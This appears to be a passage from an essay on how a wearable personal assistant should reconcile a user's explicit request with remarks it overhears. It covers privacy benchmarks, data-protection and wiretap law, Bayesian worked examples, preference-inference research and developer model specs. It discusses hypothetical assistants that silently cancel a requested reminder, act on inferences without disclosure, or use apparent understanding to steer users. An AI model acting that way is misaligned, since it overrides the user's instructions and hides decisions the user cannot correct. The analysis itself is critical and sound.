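These studies, and the EAR wearers who soon got used to their recorders, suggest that many people would hold back only for a while. But none of this research tested a device that acted on what people said. Getting used to a device also weakens consent, because a person who has forgotten about a microphone speaks freely without agreeing to anything at that moment. Two of Shaikh and colleagues' participants sometimes forgot that the program was running.

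### Tests of assistants

Shaikh and colleagues tried to build Nissenbaum's theory into their program. Before storing anything, the program runs an audit that looks up what it has already recorded about the user's sharing habits. A language model then identifies, among other things, what type of data the new material is, whom it concerns and who would receive it, and decides whether to keep it. For example, if a professor who never shares passwords types one into a bank's website, the audit should stop the program from storing it.

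The researchers tested this on 18 people's email. Participants flagged 7 of 180 statements about themselves as violating their privacy. One person was surprised that the program had named friends, and no one asked those friends for their views. Another flagged statements that came from a phishing email and had nothing to do with them. The researchers give no figure for the program without the audit, so the result doesn't show how many violations the audit prevented.

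A later mistake is more relevant to overheard talk. When the program watched people's screens, the audit treated one participant's discussion of sensitive topics with other people as a reason to allow saving them. Contextual integrity was meant to prevent this error. What someone tells a friend doesn't show what she would tell a computer, but an audit that learns from her conversations could treat everything she confides as evidence that she doesn't mind sharing.

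In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested whether assistants keep remembered facts out of messages where they don't belong. They invented ten people with an average of 147 remembered facts each, about such things as health, money and relationships. For each person, GPT-5 labelled the facts as necessary or inappropriate in about 45 situations, such as applying for a bank loan. It did this while playing three characters with different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. Models then wrote messages for these people in those situations.

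| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The leak rates look high partly because a fact counts as leaked if it appears in even one wrong message, across every situation and five drafts of each. But an assistant that writes for someone every day has as many chances to leak a fact. If a fact has a 1% chance of appearing in any one message, the chance that it appears in at least one of 40 is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. With one draft per task, GPT-5's leaks rose from 0.1% of facts after one task to 9.6% after 40.

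The models often picked the right subject but included too much about it. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it shared 82% of the financial facts the office needed and leaked 14% of those the office didn't need. Telling models to protect privacy didn't solve this, because they tended to share everything or nothing rather than only what each situation called for.

These models are from 2024 and 2025, and a model supplied the labels. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) adds that the released data lack many of the labels and some remembered facts make sense only alongside others. Newer models may do better, but some kinds of training could make the problem worse. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes a model that, after further training to be helpful, might mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

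Instructions worked better in a test of whether models leave unsuitable preferences out of formal writing. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave models remembered preferences, such as a liking for jokes or emojis, and asked them to write to tax officials, lawyers and other formal recipients. Gemini 3 Pro applied 86% of the preferences it should have left out, and GPT-5.2 applied 41%. With an instruction to use only suitable preferences, those figures fell to 13% and 22%. However, recognizing that a joke doesn't belong in a letter to a tax office is easier than deciding what a brother should hear.

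A message to the brother would be an especially hard case, because what his sister thinks of him would seem highly relevant to it. *PiSAs* (2026) tested systems that serve several users and found that they were much worse at withholding private facts that seemed relevant to the task than ones that were clearly unrelated.

One safeguard is a checklist that the assistant applies before it sends anything. The version in *Capable but Careless* (2026) requires every detail to be necessary for the request and suitable for the recipient. It also bars anything from private notes or unrelated apps unless the user has named it. An overheard "I can't stand him" would fail every check. But the checklist covers only what an assistant sends, and the tests mainly check for private facts or unsuitable preferences in what it writes, so neither would catch an assistant that decided not to send a birthday text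 and didn't tell the user.

### What the law says

European data protection law, the GDPR, covers any information about an identifiable person, and the EU's highest court has held that this includes opinions and assessments. A profile note saying that the woman dislikes her brother is therefore personal data about both of them. The law gives extra protection to information about matters such as health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, and the court ruled in 2022 that this protection extends to details from which someone could deduce such a trait. Inferring that she is depressed would need a stronger legal basis than inferring that she is tired of her brother.

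The GDPR exempts people acting for purely personal or household purposes, which may cover the woman when she records dinner at home. The exemption doesn't cover a company that processes the recording for her, so her husband and brother could have rights against the company, such as a right to see what it holds about them, even if they have none against her.

In the United States, federal wiretap law generally allows someone to record a conversation if one participant consents, and that participant can be the person wearing the recording device. California and roughly a dozen other states require everyone's consent, at least for confidential conversations. Even the looser rule gives little protection to a wearer whose watch picks up a private conversation in the next room, because nobody in that conversation has consented. Deleting the audio may not help, because the federal law covers using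 a device to acquire the contents of a conversation, even if nobody keeps a recording. Customers talking loudly in a café have less protection, because they can't reasonably expect not to be overheard.

American law on inferred traits varies by state. California's privacy act counts an inference as personal information if a company uses it to build a profile of someone's preferences or character, so residents can ask to see it. But *the danger of contextual integrity* notes that state privacy laws still rely mostly on notice and choice, an approach Nissenbaum thinks can't work.

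## How to weigh the two sources when they disagree

The law or a lack of consent may rule out using overheard talk altogether. Otherwise, the assistant has a request from Sunday and a remark from Thursday that conflict. It could treat both as noisy evidence about whether the woman wants to keep up a relationship with her brother, and combine them using a standard rule from probability theory.

### Bayes' rule for one request and one complaint

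Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds. A probability of 75% is the same as odds of 3 to 1, or simply 3. The rule says how far a new piece of evidence should move them:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if she wants the relationship ÷ chance of it if she doesn't)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

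The numbers in this example are invented. The assistant starts with even odds, or 1, that the woman wants to keep the relationship. The chance of a request like Sunday's is 0.8 if she does and 0.3 if she doesn't, since she might still make the request because her mother is in the room. The chance of a complaint like Thursday's is 0.4 if she wants the relationship, since people complain about relatives they love, and 0.7 if she doesn't.

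- After the request: 1 × 0.8/0.3 ≈ 2.67, or 73%
- After the complaint: 2.67 × 0.4/0.7 ≈ 1.52, or 60%

The complaint counts against the request but doesn't cancel it. How much it counts depends on the ratio of the two chances, not on how angry she sounded. People in the EAR recordings differed greatly in how often they criticised others. For a habitual critic, the two chances might be 0.9 and 0.95, and her complaint would leave the answer at 72%. For someone who rarely criticises anyone, they might be 0.02 and 0.2, and the same complaint would lower the answer to 21%.

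### Ten complaints

A watch that listens all week might record ten complaints. If the assistant multiplies the odds that she wants the relationship by 0.4/0.7 for each one, two complaints bring the probability below half. After all ten, the odds are about 0.01, and the assistant is 99% sure that she doesn't want it.

That multiplication is correct only if the complaints are independent once we know what she wants, meaning that nothing else makes them cluster. If her brother forgot their mother's birthday and she told ten people, the watch has recorded one grievance ten times. The simplest correction is to count it once, which puts the answer back at 60%.

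A fuller correction adds the bad week to the model. In the table below, a woman who wants the relationship is equally likely to be having an ordinary week or a bad one. Her chance of complaining in any one conversation is 0.1 in an ordinary week and 0.7 in a bad one, which averages to the 0.4 used above.

| What is true of her | At the start | Chance of the request | Chance of each complaint | After the request and one complaint | After the request and ten |
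|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the relationship, ordinary week | 25% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 7.5% | almost 0% |
| Wants the relationship, bad week | 25% | 0.8 | 0.7 | 52.8% | 57.1% |
| Doesn't want the relationship | 50% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 39.6% | 42.9% |

After ten complaints, the chance that she wants the relationship is still 57%, and another hundred that week would not change that. They would confirm that she is fed up, but she would complain just as often if she were having a bad week as if she wanted nothing more to do with him. The assistant would learn more from complaints with separate causes. If three unrelated incidents had each led to one complaint, the original calculation would give 33%.

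The dependence matters because the woman made her request once, after thinking about it, while the microphone records new speech every hour. An assistant that ignores the dependence will follow the recordings almost regardless of what she asked for. The same mistake can favour the request, for example if the assistant counts each "OK" she uses to dismiss a reminder as a new statement that she wants to stay in touch.

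Conversations in which her brother comes up and she doesn't complain are evidence too. If her chance of complaining when he comes up is either 0.4 or 0.7, each such conversation favors 0.4 by a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.3, or 2. Suppose he came up in 20 independent conversations and she complained in ten. Counting all 20 gives odds of about 10 to 1 for 0.4, or a probability of 91%. A system that had saved only the ten complaints would calculate 1%. An assistant that works from summaries can make this error, because a summary is more likely to mention that she complained about her brother than that she didn't.

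### A separate model for each kind of signal

The chances of 0.8 and 0.4 have to come from somewhere. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general recipe, which they developed for robots. They treat anything a person does as a choice from a set of options, and they assume that she tends to choose what serves her wants. The chance that she gives signal *c* is then:

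P(*c*) = exp(β × value of *c*) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all her options

A signal's value is how well the robot behaviour it stands for would give the user what she wants. β measures how reliably she picks the better option. When β is zero, she chooses at random, and as β rises, she makes fewer mistakes.

People often reveal their preferences by choosing among options that nobody has listed. When someone switches a robot off, she could have done nothing, so the robot should conclude that she preferred stopping it to letting it do whatever it was about to do. A robot could obey the instruction "Do not go into the water" by standing still forever, but someone who wanted that would have said so. Jeon and colleagues also count information that people reveal unintentionally as evidence of their preferences. If the shoes by a front door are in a neat row, somebody probably cares about tidiness.

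In the simplest model of the Sunday request, she either asks for help or doesn't. A 0.8 chance of asking then means that β times the advantage of asking is about 1.39, and a 0.3 chance means that it is about −0.85. If the assistant decides that people make such requests half as carefully and halves β, the chances become 0.67 and 0.40. The likelihood ratio falls from 2.67 to about 1.7, so the same words are much weaker evidence.

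The complaint is harder to model. Her options were everything else she might have said to her friend, and *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) points out that parts of the recipe need a very large or even infinite set of options. A deeper problem is that the recipe assumes a signal roughly serves the goal the robot should pursue. On Thursday she may have been choosing words to keep her friend company, in which case the assistant can learn more from them about the friendship than about her brother. Jeon and colleagues accept that their recipe won't fit every kind of behaviour. An assistant would need one model of how people instruct software and another of how they talk to friends.

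They also state the condition that the ten complaints violated, which is that the probabilities of different kinds of signals can be multiplied together only if the signals are independent given what the person wants. This can fail because people choose which kind of signal to give. In a simulation, a person could either correct a robot's route or switch the robot off. A robot that took the unchosen option into account learned more than one that didn't.

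The woman could also have told the assistant on Thursday evening to stop the reminders, but she left them on. If the chance that she leaves them on is 0.95 when she wants the relationship and 0.6 when she doesn't, the odds that she wants it rise from 1.52 to 2.41, which is a probability of 71%. But she may have forgotten about the reminders. In the simulations, a robot that treated the choice of signal as evidence did badly when the person had chosen without thinking.

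### Speakers who are teaching

The same behaviour can mean different things depending on whether the person is trying to teach. In an example from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019), a robot watches someone walk to a destination to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. The pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed too, someone who is just walking is equally likely to take either route, but someone who wants to teach the robot will walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is allowed, then sees the person take the pavement. It should now put the chance that the grass is allowed at one in three if she was just walking, and at zero if she was teaching.

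Milli and Dragan call the person who is just walking "literal" and the teacher "pedagogic". "Literal" here means that she pursues her own ends without considering what an observer will learn, not that her words are true at face value.

On Sunday the woman was partly teaching. She knew the assistant would act on her words, so it can reasonably read something into what she left out, such as any limit on how often to call. On Thursday she was literal, in the sense that she wasn't trying to inform the assistant. She had no reason to add "but I'd be sorry to lose him", so the assistant can infer very little from the omission. If she had said "I can't stand him" to the assistant when it proposed a call, those words would have been close to an instruction.

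An assistant will sometimes be unsure which kind of speech it has. Milli and Dragan prove that, when a person and a robot share a goal, mistaking a literal person for a teacher is never better than mistaking a teacher for a literal person, and can be worse. The proof compares both mistakes with the case where the robot correctly treats a literal person as literal. If a teacher replaces the literal person, the pair does at least as well, because the teacher is trying to help the robot. If the literal person instead gets a robot that expects a teacher, the pair does no better, because the original robot was designed for a literal person.

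They tested this on data from 60 people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles, where some colours lost them points. Some participants knew that a learner would study their route. Even with the people who were trying to teach, a program that assumed no teaching identified the penalised colours more accurately than one that assumed teaching, though the difference could be due to chance. This is partly because people teach inconsistently. The model that assumed teaching was the better fit for only 70% of the people who were trying to teach.

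The proof doesn't directly cover the woman's conversation with a friend, because that conversation isn't a game she and her assistant play together. It still supports a cautious default of assuming that overheard talk contains no message for the assistant. This default would stop working if she learned that the assistant acts on what it overhears and began choosing her words accordingly.

Milli and Dragan also show that one model can be better than another at predicting what people do and still be worse at inferring what they want. An assistant that correctly predicts the woman's next complaint may still misunderstand her feelings about her brother.

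### Experiments that combine signals

In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) built a program that learns a simulated person's goals from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and orders to stop. The program uses a separate formula for each kind of signal and combines the signals by Bayes' rule. On a scale from 0 (acting at random) to 100 (acting about as well as a program that knew the goals), it scored 100 in a small grid world with a cliff. Learning from each kind of signal separately and averaging the results scored 55.

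The program also worked well with most kinds of bad data. In two grid worlds, it kept at least 90% of its score when the researchers corrupted the comparisons, the ratings or the stop orders. When they corrupted the demonstrations, it kept only 38% in one world and 50% in the other, even though it had received only one demonstration and 256 stop orders. So a rare signal can also do great damage if the model gives it too much weight, and an assistant could make that mistake with a request someone made once to please her mother. But Baur and colleagues simulated all the feedback and assumed that the signals were independent, so their results don't show how the method would handle related signals such as ten complaints about one birthday.

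*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can leave less doubt about someone's goals than demonstrations or corrections, because they can cover any two courses of action, including ones that would never come up together. Listening to the woman for a year might not reveal whether she would rather have a long call every month or a short one every week, but asking her one question could. In the simulations by Jeon and colleagues, though, the robot learned most from demonstrations when it knew little, and comparisons were better for settling details later.

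Ellis and Huang (2026) also compared real people's statements with their choices in *Should I State or Should I Show?* They asked 267 Americans to make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of a person's later choices from the earlier ones and 71% from the instructions, compared with 65% when it knew nothing about the person. Just two well-chosen earlier choices did as well as the instructions. The test favours choices somewhat, because it used later choices as the standard of what people wanted.

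Ellis and Huang also gave the models both sources at once. When the two led to different predictions, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, 49% of the time. The researchers suspect that the companies' training methods explain the gap, but they didn't test this. An assistant built on a language model already gives some weight to each source, even if nobody at the company chose the weights. Users may not be able to choose well either. When participants picked which version of the AI should act for them, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the more accurate one, which is not reliably better than chance.

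Stated preferences also differ in how well they predict a user's judgments. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 1,396 people who said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity in a chatbot's answers, then rated real answers. People who asked for shorter answers in written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, but their general priorities didn't predict how much weight they gave it. An assistant may therefore need to model "Family matters to me" separately from "a call every other week", even though the user says both deliberately.

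Chen and colleagues also found that information about an individual improved predictions of that person's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved them by 1.11. Most participants had only about six conversations, so a longer record might help more. With a new user, however, what the assistant assumes about people in general may matter more than anything the user has told it.

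The idea of one hidden fact is a simplification. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) simulated 756 histories of users whose preferences depended on the situation and sometimes changed. One user wanted classical methods in papers written with one colleague and computational methods with another. Ten models tried to infer the preference that applied to a new request. At best, just under half of what a model inferred was correct, and no model found more than 65% of what it should have. Newer models may do better, but the woman's preferences about her brother may also depend on the situation. If she wants help with his birthday but not with weekly calls, both of her statements are accurate.

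### What more data can't settle

Every calculation so far relied on an assumption about how a person's wants lead to her words. More data can't replace that assumption because, as mentioned earlier, behaviour alone doesn't reveal both what someone wants and how rational she is. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this by showing that, whatever she does and whatever wants an observer attributes to her, some set of biases and mistakes would connect the two.

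In the brother example, a second assistant might think the woman is contrary. It gives her a 0.3 chance of making the request if she wants the relationship and 0.8 if she doesn't, and a 0.7 chance of complaining if she wants it and 0.4 if she doesn't. After Sunday and Thursday, it puts the chance that she wants the relationship at 40%, while the first assistant put it at 60%. Because both started from even odds, they expect the same pattern of requests and complaints, so no recording of her could show which is right. Hardly anyone would believe the second assistant, but our reasons for doubting it come from what we already assume about people.

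Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't reveal what she wants, because a person who competently pursues what she wants takes about as long to describe as one who wants the opposite and consistently acts against it. Some of the shortest explanations are absurd, such as that she wants whatever she does, or that she wants nothing and acts by rote. They argue, though they don't prove, that a realistic explanation must be longer because it has to specify all her biases. For example, in one experiment they cite, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and seemed to affect offers for chocolate more than offers for wine.

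They also give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, Bob bets with great confidence, and she calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from her cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to charm him by losing, and has concluded from his confidence that he must have the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, though her goals are opposite. An observer would watch her play other games, but interpreting those would also depend on assumptions about people.

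Talking is also behaviour, so the result still applies to a record that includes speech as well as clicks and calls. Armstrong and Mindermann call the beliefs an observer has to start with "normative assumptions", and they think people judge one another successfully because they share many of these assumptions.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this to people who learn from distorted experience. Suppose 60% of the woman's calls with her brother go well, but she registers only half of the good ones as good. She will decide whether to call him exactly as an unbiased woman would if 30% of the calls went well. The paper proves that an observer who sees only the choices can never tell two such people apart. However long it watches, the odds it assigns to one explanation over the other don't change.

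Their observer doesn't find out how the calls went, but a watch might pick up both the call and what she said about it afterwards. That would help if the assistant could judge whether a call went well without relying on her account. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can detect one kind of bias, in which people discount bad news that conflicts with their expectations, by making a series of their choices fail. A biased person carries on after an unbiased one would have given up. For an assistant, this would mean sabotaging her calls to see whether she kept ringing. Even that can fail if her bias doesn't depend on what she expects.

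*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes a gentler method of training a model on tasks where researchers already know or can label what people want. In Khambatta and colleagues' news experiment, models similarly learned from people who had said what they would ideally read. Both methods still require an assumption, because somebody has to decide which answers count as what people want.

### Whether her own wishes can settle it

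The woman herself is the obvious person to supply the assumption. Ashton and Franklin argue that people's preferences about their own preferences are more stable than ordinary wants. Passing a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but not her wish to be healthy. They suggest that a system should show the user what it has inferred about her and treat any inference she rejects as an anomaly.

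Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that a person's own assessment can simply fill the gap. What people say about their values can change with the order of the questions, and people can fail to see their own biases. In one study of choices between gambles, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. Ashton and Franklin add that a system could manipulate people's preferences about their own preferences.

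A statement about her wants is one more thing she has said, so the assistant needs a reason to trust it over the complaint, and the record can't provide one. Someone has to decide that considered statements carry more authority, since this can't be discovered from facts about her. That decision can be sensible, especially when the matter is her own calendar.

Once someone has made that decision, her wishes are very useful. Suppose she tells the assistant, "When I'm angry with him, don't take it as a change of mind." She is explaining how what she wants affects what she says, which a year of recordings couldn't establish. If the assistant believes her completely, it should treat a complaint as equally likely whether or not she wants the relationship. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the estimate stays at the 73% that followed from her request, however often she complains.

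However, she might be wrong about herself, as Huckleberry Finn was, or her feelings might change, so the assistant could give complaints a ratio slightly below 1. With chances of 0.65 and 0.7, ten independent complaints would lower the answer only to 56%, but fifty would lower it to 6%. Because of her statement, one bad week would not override her request, but several years of separate grievances still could.

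## What an assistant should do with a mismatch

Suppose the assistant estimates a 60% chance that the woman wants to keep up with her brother. It still has to decide what to do about a reminder due on Friday. It can send the reminder because she asked for it, or cancel it because of what it overheard. It can also ask her what she wants, or show her what it has concluded and let her correct it.

### Four policies

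Following the instruction works best when the instruction is narrow and easy to withdraw. If the woman was just venting on Thursday, she gets the reminder she wanted, and if she meant what she said, she can swipe it away. The policy does harm when her circumstances have changed and she hasn't thought to tell the assistant. Suppose that last year she told it to share her calendar with her husband. She is now leaving him, which the watch picked up when she told a friend, and she puts the friend's address in her calendar for Monday. If the assistant kept following the old instruction, it would show her husband where to find her.

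The assistant can act on an inference without telling her if the change is small and she will notice it and can undo it. If the watch picks up that she has a dentist's appointment at noon on Friday, the assistant can move the reminder to the evening, and she would hardly want to be asked about it. But if it cancels the reminder because of Thursday's remark and she misses her brother's birthday, she may think she forgot. She can't correct a decision she doesn't know about, and the assistant may take her silence as agreement.

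Silent mistakes could also be biased in one direction. The model that Yun and colleagues tested on a month of chats tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. An assistant with the same bias would be too ready to believe that a woman wanted to be free of a family duty.

Asking works best when she knows the answer and the assistant can't work it out. It does harm when the question reveals too much. A notification that reads "You said you can't stand your brother. Cancel his call?" could appear on her phone while he is sitting next to her. Thursday evening, when she is still angry, would also be a bad time to ask. On Friday morning the assistant could say, "Your call with your brother is due today. Keep it, move it or skip it?" That wording doesn't quote her, but it also hides why the assistant is asking, so she should be able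 to find out.

Showing the evidence is most useful for conclusions the assistant will keep and reuse. If her profile lists the three remarks behind "wants less contact with her brother", she may notice that her friend made one of them and that another was about a different man. Yun and colleagues cite a study in which people found a chatbot easier to use when it displayed its understanding of the conversation and separated what it had inferred from what it had assumed.

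Such a list is harmful because it gathers in one place every unkind thing she has said about her brother, including remarks made in conversation with people who never agreed to be recorded. She may not enjoy reading it, and it would be worse if her brother read it. She may also accept the explanation when it is wrong, like the man who gave up his own answer about national security.

### When to ask

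An assistant doesn't have to use the same policy for everything. A simple rule is to ask when the chance of an error, multiplied by its cost, exceeds the cost of the interruption:

ask if *p* × *C* > *I*

Here *p* is the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong, *C* is how bad the mistake would be and *I* is how much the question would burden the user. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft described a similar calculation in 1999 for LookOut, a program that read a user's email for signs that they might want to schedule something. Depending on how likely that was, the program did nothing, offered to help or went ahead.

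Suppose the woman values the attention it takes to answer a question at 50p. Suppose also that on Sunday she asked the assistant to book a ticket to her brother's for Christmas. The only good fare is £300 and non-refundable, and it will rise by £150 tomorrow. These amounts are invented.

| What the assistant does without asking | Chance it is wrong | Cost if wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
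| Sends Friday's reminder | 40% | £0.20 | £0.08 |
| Cancels Friday's reminder | 60% | £40 | £24 |
| Buys the ticket | 40% | £300 | £120 |
| Doesn't buy the ticket | 60% | £150 | £90 |

The assistant should send the reminder without asking, because the expected cost of doing so, 8p, is less than the cost of a question. It shouldn't cancel the reminder without asking, since she would mind a missed birthday far more than an unwanted notification. For the ticket, it should ask, because even the cheaper guess has an expected cost of £90.

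A better estimate of what she wants would hardly change these decisions. An unwanted reminder bothers her less than a question would, so the assistant would never need to ask before giving one. It could buy the ticket without asking only if the chance of a mistake was below one in 600, and it is unlikely to become that sure from overheard talk, however much it hears. Months of recordings would most affect decisions between these extremes, where a mistake is a few times as bad as a question.

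The rule assumes that her answer settles the matter. If she might say yes to the ticket and later regret it, the assistant should count only how much asking would reduce the risk. The burden of a question also varies. The tenth in a day is more annoying than the first, and people who get too many start approving things without reading them. The assistant could reduce this burden by saving less urgent questions until she next opens the app.

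Someone also has to decide whose costs to count. A missed call costs her brother something too, and he isn't the assistant's user.

### What developers tell their assistants

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wants its models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training them. It says Claude should look beyond the words of a request to the user's "final goals", meaning the motives behind it, and to the user's long-term wellbeing. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. By the same reasoning, an assistant might mention to the woman that she seems fed up with her brother, but leave the reminder as it is.

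Askell and colleagues also set limits on this. Claude should respect a user's right to make decisions about their own life, shouldn't assume too much about what the user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. They accept forms of reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection", which is close to Frankfurt's standard. But they also want Claude to give weight to a user's flourishing, which is closer to what Gabriel calls interests. These standards can conflict, and Anthropic generally prefers to leave that to Claude's judgment.

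The constitution comes closest to addressing overheard talk when it distinguishes between the people who instruct Claude and the material Claude reads. Users are people who interact with Claude in the conversation. Documents, search results and similar material are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. A transcript of Thursday's conversation seems to count as an input, even though the woman is one of the speakers. So if she had told her friend, "I should just block his number," Claude shouldn't block it.

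That reading settles whether an overheard remark is a command, but not how much the remark should count as information or whether Claude should have had the transcript in the first place. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be honest and considerate towards people it isn't working for, such as her brother, without representing their interests. So Claude shouldn't send him a cruel text, but it doesn't have to argue for more calls.

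OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how conversations, memories and "other contextual evidence" should inform a model's view of what people want. That phrase is broad enough to include a transcript of a conversation with a friend. But evidence can inform a model's view without overriding an instruction, and it is hard to decide what a model should do when the two conflict.

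OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) divides a model's default behaviours into two kinds. Context alone can change some, such as tone and style, but others, such as truthfulness and objectivity, change only when someone gives an explicit instruction and "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". OpenAI doesn't apply this distinction to overheard talk, but if an inference can't override some of the company's defaults, it would be odd to let one override a user's explicit request.

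Since September 2025, the Spec has also included principles for models that take actions. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), a model should act only within a scope that the user has agreed to. It should also disclose irreversible actions and prefer reversible ones. Silently cancelling a reminder seems to breach both principles, especially if the birthday passes before she finds out. However, OpenAI allows the agreement to be implicit, and a company could argue that the woman agreed to let the assistant act on what it heard when she turned on the watch.

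The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader how to handle difficult cases. A user's request that conflicts with their complaint to a friend is one such case. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

### Co-reasoning

In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, the Oxford philosopher Benjamin Lang (2025) offers a fuller proposal for what to do when a person's words and conduct disagree. Lang imagines a personalised adviser that keeps two models of its user, one of the person she is and one of the person she hopes to become. The adviser recommends whatever it predicts will narrow the gap between them. Lang would build the models from both what she tells the adviser and data about what she does, since people can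 lack insight into themselves and data are easy to misinterpret.

The difficulty comes when a user rejects the adviser's picture of her. In Lang's example, a lapsed vegetarian is staying with a generous host who offers her a meat dish. She asks the adviser what to do, and it reminds her that she wants to give up meat. She replies that this isn't who she is.

The adviser may have misunderstood the user from the start, in which case she will probably say she never held that value. Or she may have changed, and will say she no longer holds it. She may also still hold it and be making an excuse, or not know her own mind, and then either statement could be false. An adviser that "drops anchor" keeps her to her old values and may ignore a real change. One that "chases the horizon" accepts whatever she now says and may indulge a moment's weakness. Lang calls this choice the anchoring problem.

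Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser confronts the user with the discrepancy and they discuss it. Both have to give reasons, and the more sudden, significant and unexplained a change is, the more explanation the adviser expects before it revises its models. The user has to defend only her claim that she has changed, not the new value itself. If the discussion doesn't settle the question, the adviser leaves its models unchanged and waits for more evidence.

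By default, the adviser supports the view the user has endorsed after deliberation. Lang treats this default as open to challenge, because a motive that someone doesn't yet endorse may be the beginning of a new value. Lang suggests that this may have happened to Huck Finn.

Such an adviser might say to the woman in June, "In January you wanted to stay close to your brother, and you've skipped the last five calls. Has something changed?" She might answer that he belittles her every time and she has had enough. That would explain the change, and the adviser should accept it. Or she might look guilty and say that she keeps putting the calls off. Lang suggests that feeling you have let yourself down is a sign of weakness of will, and that feeling distant from the old aim is a sign of real change, but doesn't treat either as proof.

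Lang gives weight to the user's own account partly because an adviser can't see the life around her. An assistant listening through a watch could hear some of that life, so it would find many more discrepancies to raise. But "I can't stand him" fits all the explanations, so the assistant would still need to talk to her. Overhearing would mainly help it decide what to bring up.

### Nagging, paternalism and persuasive mistakes

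An assistant that raised every discrepancy would be unbearable, because people often say inconsistent things about their families and few want to explain them to it. Yun and colleagues note a similar problem in designing chatbots that interview people, where aggressive questioning can make people feel that the chatbot has invaded their privacy. The rule for asking sets a reasonable limit here too, so the assistant should raise a discrepancy only if her answer could change something important enough to justify the interruption.

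The questions could also affect the answers. Lang's adviser asks a user who has lost faith in a moral theory why it no longer seems correct, and what about it is too demanding. The poster experiment by Wilson and colleagues suggests that such questions can change what people want, so a long discussion about the woman's brother could leave her thinking she doesn't love him. The adviser would then record a change of values that its own questions caused.

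The charge of paternalism concerns what the adviser does when it isn't convinced. Lang says the adviser holds the user to account without vetoing or coercing her, by refusing to revise its models until she has supported the change. That is harmless while the models only produce advice, but if they also control her reminders, refusing to revise them amounts to a veto. If she says "stop reminding me to call him", the assistant should stop without making her prove that she means it.

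To avoid this, the assistant should stop the reminders at once, but it can leave the profile entry unchanged until it has a better idea of why she stopped them. An exception is when a user has asked the assistant to push back. If she once said, "Don't let me cancel the gym just because I'm tired," an assistant that argues with her is doing what she wanted, at least until she withdraws that request too.

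It is harder to protect people from a fluent but wrong account of themselves. In 1948, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students what he said were individual personality sketches based on a test they had taken. They all got the same text, taken largely from an astrology book, and on average they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. A language model can write something far more specific, with quotations from the reader's own messages.

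In Yun and colleagues' study, 13 of the 20 participants left convinced that AI can understand human values, although most participants had said that a questionnaire represented their own values better than the model did. The researchers warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses the appearance of understanding to deceive or steer people.

Lang accepts that a user who thinks the adviser is cleverer than she is, or has seen more of her life than she remembers, may believe its false claims about her and then live up to them. The risk is greatest for people who are isolated, impressionable or constantly consulting the adviser. Lang proposes that the adviser be restrained by default, for example by giving factual answers in plain text without trying to stir the user's emotions. Lang adds that advertisers, politicians and friends already influence what people value. That comparison isn't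 very reassuring, because advertisers don't have months of recordings of a user to back up their claims about her.

Some precautions are simple. The assistant could ask the user for her own view before showing its inference, as Koo and colleagues did in their study of chat logs. It could include the evidence against its conclusion, such as the evening she spent worrying about her brother's job. A company could also test whether users check their profiles by giving volunteers someone else's profile and seeing how many accept it.

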